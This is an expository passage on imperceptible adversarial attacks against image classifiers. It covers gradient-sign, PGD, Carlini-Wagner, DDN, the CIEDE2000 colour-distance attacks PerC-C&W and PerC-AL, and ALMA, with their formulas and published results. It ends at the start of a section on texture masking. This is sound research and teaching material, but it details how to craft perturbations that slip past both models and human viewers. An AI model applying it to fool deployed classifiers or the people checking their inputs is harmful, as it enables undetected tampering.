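# Imperceptible adversarial examples: colour distance, frequency limits and invertible networks

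## What an adversarial example is and why pixel norms misjudge visibility

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or chosen output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Around 2013, two groups independently showed that small, deliberate changes to an input could make a model return the wrong label. The difference between the altered image and the original is the *perturbation*, usually written $\delta$. Attackers generally want nobody to see it because, as Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) point out in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, a person who spots the tampering can often prevent the harm by ordinary means.

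In a *white-box* attack, the attacker can use the model's parameters and gradients to compute how a small change to any pixel value would shift the output. Many real attackers lack that access, but they can still exploit *transfer*. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes how an image made to fool one model often fools another, so an attacker can build it on a model they own and use it against one they cannot inspect.

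A *targeted* attack aims at one chosen wrong class, and an *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong class. The difference is large on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where an untargeted attack may only change one breed of sled dog into another. The *attack success rate* is the share of images for which the attack changes the output as intended, and it depends on which images are counted. If a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an untargeted attacker needs no perturbation for the other 20%. In the ImageNet tests of *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) excluded such cases by attacking only images that the classifier had got right.

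### The optimisation problem

Nearly every attack solves some version of one problem. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of $n$ pixel values, $C$ gives the classifier's label, $t$ is the target class and $D$ is some distance between the two images. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. For an untargeted attack, the condition on the target becomes $C(x+\delta)\neq y$, where $y$ is the correct label.

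Another version of the problem fixes a maximum distance $\epsilon$ and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it. Rony and colleagues explain that this version is easier because an algorithm that steps outside the permitted distance can simply pull the perturbation back in. No such simple correction exists when the algorithm must adjust the perturbation's size while keeping the image on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary.

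For $D$, most attacks use an Lp norm of the perturbation:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$ this is the ordinary Euclidean length, which measures the perturbation's overall energy. As $p$ goes to infinity it becomes L-infinity, the largest change to any pixel value. Some attacks use L0, which counts how many pixels changed. Papers quote L-infinity either on a scale from 0 to 1 or in the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, so "$\epsilon = 8$" and "$\epsilon = 8/255$" mean the same bound.

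L2 and L-infinity can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. In a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, with three values per pixel, changing every value by one level gives an L-infinity norm of only 1/255 but an L2 norm of about 2. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L-infinity norm of 1, the maximum possible, but an L2 norm of only 1. Attacks on real photographs show the same trade-off. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) ran several standard targeted attacks on 1,000 images. For the attack that limits L-infinity, the largest change to any value averaged 1.6 levels, but the L2 norm was 2.5. Two attacks that minimise L2 had L2 norms below 1, but their largest changes were about 8 levels.

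### The attacks that later methods modify

**Gradient sign.** A linear model shows why tiny changes can matter so much. Suppose the model computes a score $w^\top x$. A perturbation moves the score by $w^\top\delta$, and if no element of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the most effective choice is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The score then moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The bound $\epsilon$ stays fixed while $n$ runs to hundreds of thousands for a photograph, so changes that are negligible at each pixel add up to a large one at the output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss in the place of $w$:

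$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

$J$ is the classification loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the correct label. The method needs only one gradient computation. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, it changed the label that GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier, gave to a photograph.

The single step is crude, though. Kurakin and colleagues tried it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a 2015 Google classifier. It halved the accuracy at the smallest bound they tested, 2 levels. Raising the bound lowered accuracy little further until 32 levels, and accuracy approached zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognise the picture either.

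Their remedy was to take many small steps and, after each one, clip every pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_k,y))\big\}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to one level, and at $\epsilon=16$ their rule gives 20 steps. A targeted attack flips the sign of the step and replaces $y$ with the target label, so that each step lowers the loss for that label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the procedure as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a gradient step and then projects the result onto the set of permitted images. With an L-infinity bound, the projection is the clipping above. With an L2 bound, the attack scales the gradient to unit length instead of taking its sign, and pulls the perturbation back to a sphere of radius $\epsilon$.

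**Carlini-Wagner.** Carlini and Wagner went after the smallest perturbation directly. Since an optimiser cannot easily handle the hard condition $C(x+\delta)=t$, they turned it into a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the network's raw score before conversion to probabilities. While another class has a higher logit than the target, $f$ is positive, and the optimiser can reduce it by raising the target's logit. Once the target leads by the margin $\kappa$, $f$ stays at its minimum of $-\kappa$, and the optimiser can only reduce the size of the perturbation. At $\kappa=0$, the search ends just past the decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$, such as 40, forces a confident error but requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner proposed using these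 high-confidence examples to test transfer.

Using logits in $f$ helps keep the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $f$, and the worst, the usual cross-entropy loss, produced perturbations three times as large as the best. Its gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single weight $c$ could suit the whole search. They also replaced $\delta$ with a new variable passed through a $\tanh$ function, which keeps every pixel value in range.

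The remaining difficulty is choosing $c$, because the image does not fool the classifier if $c$ is too small, and the perturbation is needlessly large if $c$ is too large. The attack therefore repeats the entire optimisation inside a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works. When Rony and colleagues ran it on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the best $c$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^{5}$ across images.

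**DDN.** Rony and colleagues removed the penalty. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm, uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and sets its length by a separate rule. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at the current image, scale it to a set length, and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the current image already fools the classifier, shrink the permitted L2 radius by 5%. If it does not, enlarge the radius by 5%.
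3. Rescale the perturbation so that its L2 norm equals the new radius.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to the 256 levels of an image file.

The radius starts at 1 and soon oscillates around the distance to the decision boundary. One enlargement followed by one reduction multiplies it by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, so the radius slowly shrinks as the attack crosses the boundary back and forth. The attack returns the smallest perturbation that worked. In an untargeted test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours to reach a mean L2 norm of 0.47. DDN reached 0.38 in under ten minutes with a success rate of 99.6%, which rose to 100% with 300 iterations.

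This was a clear success by the field's standard at the time, which was a small L2 norm. Both papers acknowledge, however, that this norm only approximates what people see.

### Near in norm, different to the eye

If a norm is to stand in for human sight, images that look alike should be close in norm (closeness is *necessary* for looking alike), and images that are close in norm should look alike (closeness is *sufficient*). Sharif and colleagues argue that neither condition holds.

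They cite earlier work on small rotations and shifts as evidence that a small norm is not necessary for two images to look alike. A slightly rotated picture of a horse still looks like the same picture, even though nearly every pixel value has changed. For two such pairs of 32-by-32 images, the L2 distance was at least 15.8 out of a possible 55.4, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of 1. An attacker who searches only within a small norm misses these examples, as does a defender who trains a network only against norm-bounded ones.

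Testing sufficiency required an experiment, so Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images by choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial examples meant to mislead only the network, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals, altered to mislead both the network and people. For the L0 test, a team member made the third group's images by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible until a digit looked like a different one. For the L2 and L-infinity tests, the researchers steered an ordinary gradient attack towards images with low structural similarity to the original (a measure defined below) for the third group, and towards high structural similarity for the second.

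| Norm and typical size of change | Unaltered | Aimed at the network only | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits, 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, objects, distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, objects, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the participants' average accuracy. In the L0 test, the people who saw the hand-edited digits were wrong 97% of the time but nearly as confident as the rest, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale. The same amount of change could leave a digit intact or turn it into another digit, depending on where it was placed.

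The L2 and L-infinity results deserve more caution, because the bounds were generous. On images this small, an L2 distance of 6 means a typical change of about 28 levels in every value. DDN needed an average distance of only 0.15 to fool an ordinary classifier of the same kind of images, and 0.67 to fool a network hardened by training on adversarial examples. Sharif and colleagues had found no published limit for invisible L2 changes and picked 6 by trial. Their L-infinity bound of 0.1 is about 25 levels. Kurakin and colleagues had stopped at 16, based on their own judgement that such perturbations look like slight noise at most. Sharif and colleagues accept that a tighter bound might make it impossible to fool people, but say it might also stop the attacks from working.

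Their test also could not establish that two images look the same. If two groups of people give the images different labels, the images certainly look different, but people can agree on a label and still see a difference. For example, a person can easily recognise a frog under visible noise. The 97% and 89% in the middle column therefore do not show that anyone failed to notice the perturbation.

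Attacks with the same pixel bound can differ widely in how noticeable their changes are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test of four attacks on models that take both images and text, all with an L-infinity bound of 16 levels, which attackers still use. Ten participants each saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. All 40 images were perturbed, so these percentages rank the attacks against each other but don't measure how often a viewer would notice any of them unprompted.

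Pixel norms remain in use despite these problems because they are easy to compute and optimise, and because a shared bound makes attacks comparable. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes their use as widespread and their relation to human perception as "not straightforward".

### Three automatic measures of image quality

Papers that give up on pixel norms usually report other measures in their place, and three recur throughout the literature on hidden perturbations.

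The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in two images, window by window. It ranges from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images using their activations in a trained neural network. According to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), it normalises the activations at each position and weights them with values learned from human judgements of similarity. It then squares the differences between the two images' weighted activations, averages them over positions and sums them over layers, so 0 means no difference.

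The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. An Inception network extracts features from both sets, each set's features are summarised by their mean and covariance, and the FID is the distance between the two summaries. Shuffling the altered images so that none is paired with its original would not change the FID, so a low FID is poor evidence that any particular image looks unchanged.

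SSIM has some of the same problems as pixel norms. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy, but 0.89 between two pictures of different animals. In *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, average SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.63 to 0.47 at L-infinity bounds of 8, 16 and 32 levels, while average LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.24 to 0.40. *RAID* declines to call even the mildest of these perturbations imperceptible on the basis of such scores. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for collecting human ratings, found no measure that compares two images in this way and can reliably replace those ratings.

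Researchers have tried four main ways to hide a perturbation besides keeping its pixel norm small. An attack can minimise the perceived colour difference, which the standard CIEDE2000 formula estimates for each pixel. It can confine the perturbation to one frequency band, such as the fine detail that a wavelet transform separates from coarse content. It can search over pixels and frequency coefficients together. Or it can build the altered image with an invertible network, a neural network that can be run backwards to recover its input exactly from its full output.

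## Minimising perceptual colour distance

People see some changes of 15 levels at a glance and miss others entirely, depending on the colour at that spot and on which channel changes. An attacker can exploit this by replacing the pixel norm $D$ in the optimisation problem with an estimate of how different two colours look. The optimiser then makes larger changes where the eye is less sensitive to them. Zhao and colleagues believed that theirs were the first attacks to optimise such an estimate directly. An earlier attack had worked in the CIELAB colour space, described below, but its inventors had not examined what they gained by using it.

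### From RGB to lightness, chroma and hue

An image file stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Three conversions turn them into coordinates that track perception more closely.

The first recovers the amount of light. Under sRGB, the usual standard for image files, a stored value $v$ between 0 and 1 stands for a light intensity of

$$\left(\frac{v+0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4},$$

except at the very dark end, where the standard uses a straight line. The curve is flat at the bottom and steep at the top. Raising a channel from 15 to 30 adds 0.8% of full intensity, while raising it from 240 to 255 adds 13%.

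The second conversion forms three weighted sums of the red, green and blue intensities: X, Y and Z. Y measures luminance and equals $0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B$, so green light contributes about ten times as much as the same amount of blue. Equal distances in XYZ do not look equal, however. For that reason, according to CIE's *Colorimetry-Part 6* (2014), the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) standardised two more uniform spaces. One of them is CIELAB, and the third conversion leads to it:

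$$L^* = 116\,f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right) - 16, \quad a^* = 500\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{X}{X_n}\right) - f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)\right], \quad b^* = 200\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right) - f\!\left(\tfrac{Z}{Z_n}\right)\right].$$

Here $f$ is the cube root for all but very dark colours, and $X_n$, $Y_n$ and $Z_n$ are the values for white. $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. $a^*$ runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and $b^*$ from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Both are zero for any grey. The conversion requires the file's colour standard and reference white, which image datasets do not record. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) assumed sRGB and a standard daylight white in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*.

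The last two quantities are the polar coordinates of $(a^*, b^*)$. *Chroma*, $C = \sqrt{a^{*2}+b^{*2}}$, is a colour's distance from grey, and *hue*, $h$, is its angle around the colour circle.

The CIE's first colour-difference formula, from 1976, was the straight-line distance between two points in CIELAB. It exaggerates differences between vivid colours. Two strong greens can be as far apart in CIELAB as two near-greys, yet people find the greens much harder to tell apart.

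### The CIEDE2000 formula

In 2001 the CIE published CIEDE2000, which keeps CIELAB but rescales each kind of difference according to where in the colour space it falls. In the notation of Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, the difference between two colours is

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_L S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}}\;.$$

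$\Delta L'$ and $\Delta C'$ are the differences in lightness and chroma. The hue term, $\Delta H' = 2\sqrt{C'_1C'_2}\,\sin(\Delta h'/2)$, converts the angle between two hues into a distance, because the same angle corresponds to a larger distance at high chroma. The factors $k_L$, $k_C$ and $k_H$ adjust for unusual viewing conditions and normally equal 1. The remaining terms correct errors in plain CIELAB distance. A bar denotes the average of the two colours' values.

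- **Near-greys.** Before computing chroma and hue, the formula multiplies $a^*$ by $1+G$, where $G = 0.5\left(1-\sqrt{\bar C^7/(\bar C^7+25^7)}\right)$. This stretches the red-green axis by half for colours close to grey and leaves vivid colours almost untouched.
- **Lightness.** $S_L = 1 + 0.015(\bar L'-50)^2/\sqrt{20+(\bar L'-50)^2}$. It equals 1 at mid-lightness and rises to about 1.75 at black and white, where differences in lightness therefore count for less.
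- **Chroma.** $S_C = 1 + 0.045\,\bar C'$. For a grey it equals 1. At a chroma of 110, which only very vivid colours reach, it is almost 6, so a difference in chroma shrinks to a sixth.
- **Hue.** $S_H = 1 + 0.015\,\bar C'\,T$, with $T = 1 - 0.17\cos(\bar h'-30°) + 0.24\cos(2\bar h') + 0.32\cos(3\bar h'+6°) - 0.20\cos(4\bar h'-63°)$. Hue differences, too, count for less between vivid colours, and $T$ adjusts the discount around the colour circle.
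- **Blue.** $R_T = -2\sqrt{\bar C'^7/(\bar C'^7+25^7)}\;\sin\!\left(60°\,e^{-[(\bar h'-275°)/25°]^2}\right)$. In the blue region, a change of chroma and a change of hue interact, so neither has a fixed effect on its own. $R_T$ captures that interaction and is practically zero everywhere else.

The test colours that Sharma and colleagues published show the combined effect. Two near-greys with a CIEDE2000 difference of exactly 1 are 0.89 apart in plain CIELAB distance, while two vivid blues with the same CIEDE2000 difference are 2.06 apart.

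Those test colours exist because programmers kept getting the formula wrong. Sharma and colleagues found several implementations online, some from reputable sources, that reproduced every worked example in the CIE's report but gave wrong answers for other colours. A typical mistake was to drop the sign of the chroma or hue difference. The first three terms are squared, so the missing sign affects only the last term, for blues. Another mistake was to average two hue angles without accounting for angles such as 359° and 1° being only 2° apart.

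Even when the code is correct, the computed colour difference has small jumps. When two hues lie almost opposite each other, a tiny change in one can flip their average by 180°. In one pair of test colours, changing a single coordinate by 0.0001 raises the difference from 7.1792 to 7.2195. A gradient-based attack will rarely meet such a jump, because a small perturbation can reverse a pixel's hue only if the pixel was already almost grey.

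### A green patch shifted in green and in blue

Zhao and colleagues motivate their method with a patch of green, RGB (15, 240, 15). They added random noise of up to 15 levels to the green channel of one copy and the same noise to the blue channel of another. The noise is visible in the first copy but, they say, not in the second. The two perturbations have the same Lp norm for every p, because they contain the same numbers.

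The largest shift in that range, 15 levels upward, is easy to work through by hand. The three colours have these coordinates:

| Colour | Lightness | $a^*$ | $b^*$ | Chroma | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (15, 240, 15) | 83.2 | −81.6 | 78.2 | 113.0 | 136.2° |
| Green raised (15, 255, 15) | 87.8 | −85.5 | 82.1 | 118.5 | 136.2° |
| Blue raised (15, 240, 30) | 83.2 | −81.2 | 76.1 | 111.3 | 136.8° |

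Plain CIELAB distance from the original is 7.19 for the green shift and 2.16 for the blue one, a ratio of 3.3.

For the green shift, CIEDE2000 divides the lightness difference of 4.65 by an $S_L$ of 1.53 to get 3.04, and the chroma difference of 5.49 by an $S_C$ of 6.21 to get 0.88. The hue hardly changes and $R_T$ is zero this far from blue, so the total colour difference is $\sqrt{3.04^2+0.88^2} = 3.17$.

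The blue shift changes lightness by only 0.03. The formula reduces its chroma difference from 1.75 to 0.29 and its hue difference from 1.26 to 0.38, for a total of 0.48. The ratio between the green and blue shifts has doubled to 6.6 because the green shift is mostly lightness, which the formula barely reduces here, while the blue shift is almost entirely chroma and hue, which it reduces heavily.

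By Rony and colleagues' rule of thumb, a CIEDE2000 difference below 1 is imperceptible, one from 1 to 2 is visible on close inspection, one from 2 to 10 is visible at a glance, and one above 10 means a different colour. On that scale, a viewer should see the green shift at once and miss the blue one, which matches what Zhao and colleagues report.

### From one pixel to a whole image

CIEDE2000 compares two colours, and an attack needs a single number for two images. Zhao and colleagues compute the difference at every pixel and take the L2 norm of the results:

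$$C_2(x,x') = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \Delta E_{00}(x_j,x'_j)^2}\;,$$

where $j$ runs over pixels. Their images measure 299 by 299 pixels, so a uniform difference of 1 at every pixel would give a C2 of exactly 299. Dividing any of their scores by 299 therefore gives the root-mean-square difference per pixel, which is easier to relate to the visibility scale.

### PerC-C&W and PerC-AL

The first of their two attacks, PerC-C&W, is the Carlini-Wagner attack with one term exchanged (PerC stands for perceptual colour). It minimises

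$$C_2(x,x') + \lambda\, f(x'),$$

where $f$ is the same logit penalty as before and $\lambda$ plays the part of Carlini and Wagner's $c$. Because every step from RGB to CIEDE2000 is a formula with a derivative, an optimiser can compute how much each pixel value contributes to the visible difference. In the green patch, a step in blue adds little to C2 and a step in green adds a lot. If both help equally to fool the classifier, the optimiser takes the step in blue.

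Like the original C&W attack, PerC-C&W requires a full optimisation for every candidate value of $\lambda$. It is also sensitive to the starting value, so Zhao and colleagues tried five, from 0.01 to 100, and kept the best, which multiplied the computation by five.

Their second attack, PerC-AL (for alternating loss), has no $\lambda$. It borrows from DDN the idea of crossing the decision boundary back and forth, and runs as follows:

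1. Start from the original image with a perturbation of zero.
2. If the current image does not yet fool the classifier, compute the gradient of the classification loss, scale it to a set length, and move the perturbation in the direction that favours the target class.
3. If the current image already fools the classifier, compute the gradient of C2 instead, scale it, and move the perturbation in the direction that lowers C2.
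4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to the levels of an image file.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of iterations, then return the successful image with the lowest C2.

Both step lengths shrink as the attack proceeds, from 1 to 0.01 for the classification step and from 0.5 to 0.05 for the colour step, so the search crosses the decision boundary in smaller and smaller steps. The attack differs from DDN in step 3. When an image fools the classifier, DDN scales the whole perturbation down by the same proportion. The colour step instead makes the largest reductions where a change is most visible for its size, and leaves changes that are barely visible for their size almost alone.

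### White-box results

Zhao and colleagues tested the attacks in 2019 on 1,000 photographs from a competition set built to match ImageNet, with Inception v3 as the classifier. Every attack in the table reached its target class on every image. The figures are averages for the largest budgets, which were 1,000 iterations for DDN and PerC-AL, and nine rounds of 1,000 iterations for the two Carlini-Wagner attacks. The last column is C2 divided by 299.

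| Targeted attack | L2 | L-infinity (levels) | C2 | Difference per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 | 1.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL's perturbations had about half the C2 of DDN's, even though their L2 norm was 38% larger and their largest single change was more than twice as large. Increasing the number of iterations from 100 to 1,000 lowered PerC-AL's C2 from 69 to 57 but raised its largest change from 12 levels to 17. This suggests that the optimiser was concentrating the perturbation into fewer, bigger changes in places where colour distance is less sensitive to them.

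The choice of optimiser mattered as much as the choice of distance. In its shortest run, three rounds of 100 iterations, PerC-C&W reached a C2 of 150, which was worse than the 136 that DDN reached in 100 iterations without accounting for perceived colour. With 100 iterations, PerC-AL came within 3% of the score that PerC-C&W reached with 9,000.

Zhao and colleagues say the visible improvement may not be great when the perturbation is small anyway. The last column of the table supports this. Even Carlini-Wagner and DDN average well under 1 per pixel, so a viewer might see no perturbation in most images, whichever attack made them.

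They expected more from high-confidence examples, whose larger margin $\kappa$ calls for a larger perturbation. This second set of scores is for untargeted attacks:

| C2, untargeted | Just past the boundary | $\kappa=20$ | $\kappa=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 255.92 | 375.74 | 576.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 54.17 | 159.00 | 241.92 |
| DDN | 46.51 | 150.68 | 238.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 33.00 | 90.86 | 136.22 |
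| PerC-AL | 26.62 | 75.43 | 115.17 |

Success stayed at 100% except at $\kappa=40$, where DDN fell to 98.1% and the gradient-sign attack to 99.9%. PerC-AL's C2 is 43% below DDN's at the boundary and 52% below at $\kappa=40$, a small relative change, but the absolute gap grows sixfold. At $\kappa=40$, DDN averages 0.80 per pixel and PerC-AL averages 0.39. Since perturbations are uneven, many of DDN's pixels probably exceed 1, so the gap could matter to a viewer. Zhao and colleagues also found that their high-confidence examples were more effective than those of Carlini-Wagner and DDN after compression and, in most comparisons, against other classifiers.

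### What a low C2 is worth

A method that minimises C2 will score well on C2. In the targeted results, the same is true of every other norm. The gradient-sign attack, which limits L-infinity, has the lowest L-infinity, and DDN, which minimises L2, has the lowest L2. PerC-AL's low C2 proves that the optimiser works and that a classifier can be fooled at a small colour distance. Whether the result is harder to see depends on whether C2 predicts what people see in a photograph. Zhao and colleagues did not test this with viewers and offer only a few example images for readers to judge on their own screens.

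There is reason to expect some connection, because CIEDE2000 is based on large studies of human colour judgements and RGB norms are not. But those studies compared one colour with another under controlled conditions, and Sharma and colleagues note that the formula applies only to small differences. BSI's *Colorimetry CIEDE2000 colour difference formula*, the British edition of the standard, limits the formula to colours that seem to belong to objects. It covers displays only when they simulate such objects and the colour values are suitably normalised. A photograph on an ordinary phone or laptop may or may not meet these conditions.

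The step from pixels to images is weaker still, because C2 ignores where the changes are. Scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves C2 unchanged, although a viewer might notice a compact blotch and miss the same changes scattered through foliage. C2 also doesn't distinguish small changes to many pixels from large changes to a few. PerC-AL's average of 57 could come from a difference of 0.19 at all 89,401 pixels, which nobody would see, or from a difference of 10 at just 33 pixels, which could look like coloured dots. If an attack's largest change rises to 17 levels while C2 falls, its changes are becoming at least somewhat more concentrated.

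Zhao and colleagues report that their perturbations, like conventional ones, do not perform well in smooth regions of low saturation, such as a pale wall or an overcast sky. The terms that most reduce the measured difference, $S_C$ and $S_H$, grow with chroma and fall to 1 at grey, so no colour change to a grey pixel gets a large reduction. Raising blue by 15 levels on the vivid green patch gave a difference of 0.48. The same change to a mid-grey, from (128, 128, 128) to (128, 128, 143), gives 7.7, sixteen times as much and easily visible. Earlier attacks that hide changes in texture struggle in all smooth regions, so colour distance extends the attacker's range, but only to smooth regions with strong colour. When Zhao and colleagues also weighted C2 by local texture, the perturbation moved out of smooth areas.

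### The augmented Lagrangian attack

Each step of PerC-AL aims either to fool the classifier or to reduce the colour distance, without accounting for the other goal. PerC-C&W optimises for both at once but needs many runs to find the right balance. Rony and colleagues proposed ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks), which also optimises for both at once but adjusts the balance as it runs. It works with any distance that has a gradient, and they ran it with CIEDE2000, LPIPS, SSIM and two Lp norms.

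ALMA first needs a number for how far the classifier is from making the mistake. For an untargeted attack, that number is

$$d = \frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}\;,$$

where $z$ are the logits, $y$ is the correct class, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ mark the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. It is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. The denominator cancels the overall scale of the logits, so a network whose logits are all a thousand times larger gives the same $d$. Carlini and Wagner's $f$ lacks that property.

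The attack then minimises $D(x+\delta,x) + P(d,\rho,\mu)$, in which $P$ is a penalty for leaving the classifier right:

$$P(d,\rho,\mu) = \begin{cases}\mu d + \mu\rho d^2 + \tfrac16\rho^2d^3 & d \ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{\mu d}{1-\rho d} & d<0.\end{cases}$$

The multiplier $\mu$ sets how heavily failure to fool the classifier is penalised, and $\rho$ controls how sharply the penalty $P$ curves. The slope of $P$ equals $\mu$ at $d=0$, and is larger for positive $d$ and smaller for negative $d$. With $\rho$ and $\mu$ both at 1, for example, the slope is 2.1 at $d=0.5$ and 0.44 at $d=-0.5$. Instead of running a binary search, the method uses this slope as the next value of $\mu$. The multiplier therefore rises while the classifier is still right and falls once it is wrong, which leaves the optimiser free to shrink the distance.

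The textbook method solves a full minimisation before each update of $\mu$, which is too slow for an attack with a few hundred iterations. Rony and colleagues instead update $\mu$ and the image together in every iteration. This made $\mu$ fluctuate, so they replaced each new value with a running average of old and new. In an L2 attack on one MNIST digit, the averaging reduced the size of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. The attack also raises $\rho$ by 20% whenever ten iterations pass without a successful image or clear progress towards one. Once it has found a successful image, it gradually reduces the step size to a hundredth of its initial value. Like PerC-AL, it returns the successful image with the smallest distance.

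Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with PerC-AL and with a Carlini-Wagner attack that uses CIEDE2000 in place of L2, which is the idea behind PerC-C&W. The attacks were untargeted, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three versions of ResNet-50, a 2015 classifier. One version had ordinary training, and two had been hardened by training on adversarial examples. These are the median distances, with success rates of at least 99.8% throughout:

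| Attack | Ordinary | Hardened (L2) | Hardened (L-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL, 100 iterations | 1.31 | 5.87 | 5.82 |
| PerC-AL, 1,000 iterations | 1.07 | 6.07 | 6.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner with CIEDE2000 | 0.80 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 0.17 | 1.51 | 1.61 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 0.13 | 1.34 | 1.46 |

ALMA's distances were smaller than PerC-AL's by a factor of eight on the ordinary network and more than four on the hardened ones. Its 100-iteration version also had a lower median than the Carlini-Wagner variant on all three networks, although that variant made thousands of passes through the network per image. Rony and colleagues describe using the same whole-image measure as Zhao and colleagues' C2, but their distances are on a different scale, so only comparisons within each set of results are safe. PerC-AL's untargeted average was 26.62 in the original tests and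 its median here is 1.07, too large a gap for a different classifier and different photographs to explain.

Rony and colleagues read PerC-AL's published code to find out why it had performed poorly, and found mistakes in the CIEDE2000 calculation that produced wrong values and wrong gradients. They confirmed this by running both teams' implementations on test colours that Sharma and colleagues had published fifteen years earlier for checking such code. The mistakes may explain why, in the table, PerC-AL did worse with 1,000 iterations than with 100 on both hardened networks, since the extra iterations would have kept optimising the wrong quantity.

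If Zhao and colleagues computed their C2 scores with the same code, those scores are wrong by an unknown amount that probably differs between attacks. The PerC attacks optimised the faulty function, while DDN and Carlini-Wagner did not, so the reported halving of C2 may overstate the true reduction in colour difference.

ALMA's own lead is harder to divide between the better optimiser and the correct formula, since Rony and colleagues did not rerun PerC-AL with the mistakes fixed. Their Carlini-Wagner variant provides some evidence, assuming that it used their corrected formula. On the hardened networks, it closed most of the gap between PerC-AL and ALMA, which suggests that ALMA's lead there came mainly from the formula. On the ordinary network, it closed less than a third of the gap, and the remaining sixfold difference between 0.80 and 0.13 must come from the way ALMA searches.

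## Hiding changes in texture and in small shifts of colour

Colour distance compares each pixel only with its original value, but the surrounding pixels also affect whether a viewer notices a change. A change is harder to see where neighbouring pixels already vary, an effect called *visual masking*. For example, a dot five levels too bright can be visible in a clear sky but not in grass.

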